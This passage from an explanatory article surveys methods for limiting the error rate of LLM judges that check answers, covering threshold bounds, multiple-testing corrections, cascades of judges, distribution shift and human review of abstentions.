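With a 5% limit on errors, the method accepted at most 21% of verdicts in any of the 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. In more than half of them, this share rounded to zero. Some of the judges' most confident verdicts were wrong, as in the Steve Carell example. Errors in the labels, which came from another model, may also have reduced the share accepted. If more than 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will seem to exceed the limit when all its verdicts are accepted.

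The method also doesn't always save many searches. At a 20% limit on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the answers from memory, but Qwen3-4B settled only 9%, and on NQ-Open and HotpotQA all the judges relied mostly on searches.

A system can meet a single error limit for all accepted verdicts even when one kind of verdict is often wrong. Suppose it accepts 1,000 verdicts under a 10% limit, and 150 of them are verdicts of "incorrect". Up to 100 verdicts can be wrong, and if all 100 are among those 150, two thirds of the rejected answers were right. A developer who uses the verdicts to block answers should set and test a threshold for "incorrect" verdicts separately. Errors may also be concentrated in one of the two steps, because the limit applies to verdicts from memory and from search together.

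### The price of searching for the best threshold

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the labels. A threshold whose true error rate is above the limit still has up to a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tried 20 such thresholds on independent samples, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. Thresholds tested on the same sample accept many of the same verdicts, so the real risk is lower, but still more than 5%.

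The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. With three thresholds on a vote share, the number of error-free verdicts needed for a 5% limit rises only from 59 to 80. But with 1,000 labeled answers, Badshah and colleagues could have up to a million pairs of thresholds to try, which would raise the number to 328. The table shows how the correction changes Qwen3-8B's coverage, in percent.

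| Dataset | 10% limit, uncorrected | 10% limit, corrected | 20% limit, uncorrected | 20% limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63 | 1 | 100 | 93 |
| NQ-Open | 2 | 0 | 82 | 5 |
| PopQA | 87 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 4 | 0 | 74 | 30 |

The paper's main results use the uncorrected method, so the 82% on NQ-Open comes without a formal guarantee. The error rate, averaged over 100 splits, stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations. This is encouraging, but weaker than a guarantee that 95% of calibration samples give a safe threshold. At a 20% limit, for example, Qwen3-8B's average error on NQ-Open was 18%. Error rates typically varied by one or two points between splits, so some splits may well have exceeded 20%.

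The correction is also much stricter than necessary, because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts. Badshah and colleagues expect a more exact method to keep most of the coverage achieved without the correction.

A simple alternative is to choose the threshold on one labeled sample and test it once on another. The choice can't depend on luck in the second sample, so no correction is needed. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the Bonferroni correction. Its judge translates mathematical answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and accepts an answer only if enough of the candidate answers have proofs. With a 15% error limit and 125 possible thresholds, the Bonferroni method found no usable threshold in any of 20 random splits of the data, while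 the two-sample method found one in 12 of them.

The Bonferroni method failed because the judge could prove too few answers. Each calibration sample had 151 problems, and the judge could prove an answer to only 28% of all problems, or about 42 in a typical sample. With the correction, a 15% limit requires 49 accepted answers even if none is wrong, compared with 19 without it. A better translation model helped more than better statistics did. It produced usable Lean statements for 79% of the candidate answers, and the Bonferroni method then succeeded in 17 of 20 splits, accepting about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy.

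When a threshold is tested on a second sample, its error rate there must be somewhat below the limit to pass. For example, if the threshold accepts 350 verdicts and the limit is 20%, at most 57 of them (16%) can be wrong. The loosest threshold that looks safe on the first sample will often fail on the second.

Labeling more calibration answers increases coverage, but the gains shrink. On HotpotQA with a 20% limit, Badshah and colleagues got an uncorrected coverage of 55% with 200 calibration answers, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500.

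### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

When a judge's confidence is too low, the question can also go to a better judge. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), each question goes first to the small model Mistral 7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral's confidence is too low, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's is too. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. The judges predict which of two summaries or chatbot replies people prefer, so the guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, not factual correctness.

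The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The researchers prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of choices that people made, and average the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot replies, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 21.7 points to 9.5. The error also fell to 11.3 points when the choices in the examples were random, so most of the improvement did not come from imitating real people. Much of it seems to come from averaging over several different prompts.

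*Trust or Escalate* tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. It needs no Bonferroni correction over thresholds because it can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The same method works for a vote share, with unanimous verdicts tested first, then 4–1, then 3–2. The first threshold must accept enough verdicts to have a chance of passing, because the procedure stops immediately if it fails.

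The team set $\delta$ to 0.1 and divided it equally among the three judges. They tested each judge's threshold only on the cases that earlier judges passed on to it, so the limit holds for each judge as well as for the whole system. The table gives results on Chatbot Arena for a target of 85% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits with 500 calibration labels each.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that reached 85% |
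|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 when at least 85% confident | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold with a measured agreement above 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, thresholds with an upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing a threshold by its measured error rate worked only about half the time. The bound raised the success rate to the guaranteed 90%, and using three judges kept coverage from falling. GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the accepted cases.

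The system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about everything when it used five simulated annotators, but about a third less when it used one, and coverage with one was still 60.9%.

For factual questions, a stronger judge and a web search solve somewhat different problems. A stronger judge may have learned a fact that the weaker one didn't, but its training doesn't cover later events, and it may have learned the same false claim.

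Fixed-order testing works best when more confident verdicts are also more accurate. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this pattern weakens when judges choose among many replies. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, the stricter of two thresholds had the lower agreement with people in 14% of threshold pairs with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. Their remedy is to have the judge make a shortlist that very probably includes the best reply, and then to accept or withhold its choice from that list. The problem should be milder in fact checking, which usually involves only two or three possible verdicts.

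### A guarantee that holds only on average

SCOPE, by the same three researchers as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, also concerns preferences. It queries the judge about each pair of replies in both orders and averages the two probabilities. Suppose a judge gives reply A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first, which would seem very confident on its own, but only 15% when A comes second. The average is 55%, so the entropy is close to its maximum and the system will probably abstain.

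This score ranked verdicts better than counting votes did. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, averaging the probabilities from two runs gave an AUROC of 0.78, while checking only whether the same two runs agreed gave 0.68. Simulated annotators gave 0.60.

SCOPE sets its threshold with a simpler rule than the Clopper–Pearson bound. If $\alpha$ is the error limit, it takes the loosest threshold for which

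$$k + 1 \le \alpha m.$$

For a 10% limit, the rule requires only 10 accepted verdicts without an error, compared with 29 under the Clopper–Pearson bound. It requires fewer because it is meant to keep the error rate within the limit only on average over many calibration samples, so a developer with one unlucky sample may exceed the limit. In tests at this limit, the average error was 9.7 to 9.9%, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%. Coverage on MT-Bench ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B to 54% for Llama-3.1-70B.

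SCOPE's rule does not always keep even the average error rate within the chosen limit. SCOPE took the rule and a key step of its proof from an earlier method called LEC. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes some of LEC's developers, gives a counterexample. The most confident 10% of predictions are always right, the next 10% always wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. With 25 labels and a 20% limit, the average error rate is 20.8%. The case is artificial and the excess is small.

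The group's new method starts from a threshold it has certified on separate labels and loosens it by a limited number of steps, which reduces the share of answers it accepts. With the error rate limited to 20% on Qwen2.5-32B's answers to TriviaQA questions, it accepted 39% of the answers, while LEC accepted 64%. Its observed error rate was about 10%, half the limit.

### When the questions, models or web pages change

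All of these guarantees depend on future answers resembling the calibration sample. Suppose a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 3% of the time on popular subjects and 20% of the time on obscure ones. If 10% of the accepted verdicts in the sample concern obscure subjects, the overall error rate is 4.7%. If users later ask more about obscure subjects and their share rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 9.8%, even though the judge and the threshold are the same.

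A new answering model can have a similar effect. At a 20% limit on NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B's coverage was 82% for its own answers but 47% for Llama-3.1-70B's. A threshold set for one model's answers may be too loose for the other's. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires recalibration.

Calibration can remain reliable when the judged replies come from different chatbots. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on replies from a completely different group. For every target from 70% to 90% agreement, the system reached the target in more than 90% of the splits. Coverage at the 85% target was 55%, compared with 63% in the original experiment. However, all the replies came from Chatbot Arena, so the users' questions were similar in kind.

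Search results can change even when the system doesn't. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months and applied the original thresholds to the new verdicts. The average error rate stayed below every limit tested. At a 20% limit on HotpotQA, the error rate was still 18%, and coverage fell from 74% to 72%. At a 10% limit on TriviaQA, coverage rose from 63% to 68%. The test covered one judge and two datasets of mostly stable facts, so it provides little evidence about news or subjects on which someone has planted false pages.

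### What to send to a person

Badshah and colleagues suggest human review for the answers on which the system abstains, but they did not carry it out. A rough calculation suggests that reviewing about a quarter of the answers could remove about a third of the errors. With a 20% limit on the error rate on HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B accepted 74% of its verdicts, and 18% of those were wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, it would accept about 7,400 verdicts, of which some 1,330 would be wrong, and send 2,600 answers to people. If the reviewers were right 90% of the time, they would add 260 errors, for a total of about 1,590, while accepting every verdict after a search would give about 2,400. With a 10% limit, people would have to review about 9,600 of the 10,000 answers.

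Reviewers may be less accurate on these answers than on ordinary ones. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 pairs of chatbot replies. On average, 90% of people chose the more popular reply when the system had given a verdict, and 82% when it had abstained. Judging facts depends less on taste, but some hard cases will involve ambiguous questions or outdated references. A single reviewer may not be able to settle those, and reviewers need a way to report a faulty question.

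Costs can help set the threshold for review. If a review costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $20, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%, assuming the reviewer is always right. The relevant error rate is that of verdicts near the threshold, which can be much higher than the average. In the five-judge example, accepting 4–1 verdicts raises the overall error rate only from 20% to 25.6%, but 35% of the 4–1 verdicts are wrong. When Wang and colleagues loosened a threshold on a set of common-sense questions, the overall error rate rose to only 7.8%, but 23% of the newly accepted answers were wrong.

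Abstentions also affect what a score means. A leaderboard that leaves out the answers on which the judge abstained will cover mostly easy ones, and may leave out more of one system's answers than another's. If a weaker fallback method handles these answers, the guarantee does not cover them. Bourigault and colleagues state this limit for their own method, which can return the most common candidate answer when it has too few proofs.

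People who review only the uncertain cases will never see a confident mistake, so it is sensible to send them a random sample of the accepted verdicts too. This also tests whether the threshold still works after the questions or models change. If the reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 59, the developer again has 95% assurance that at most 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong.
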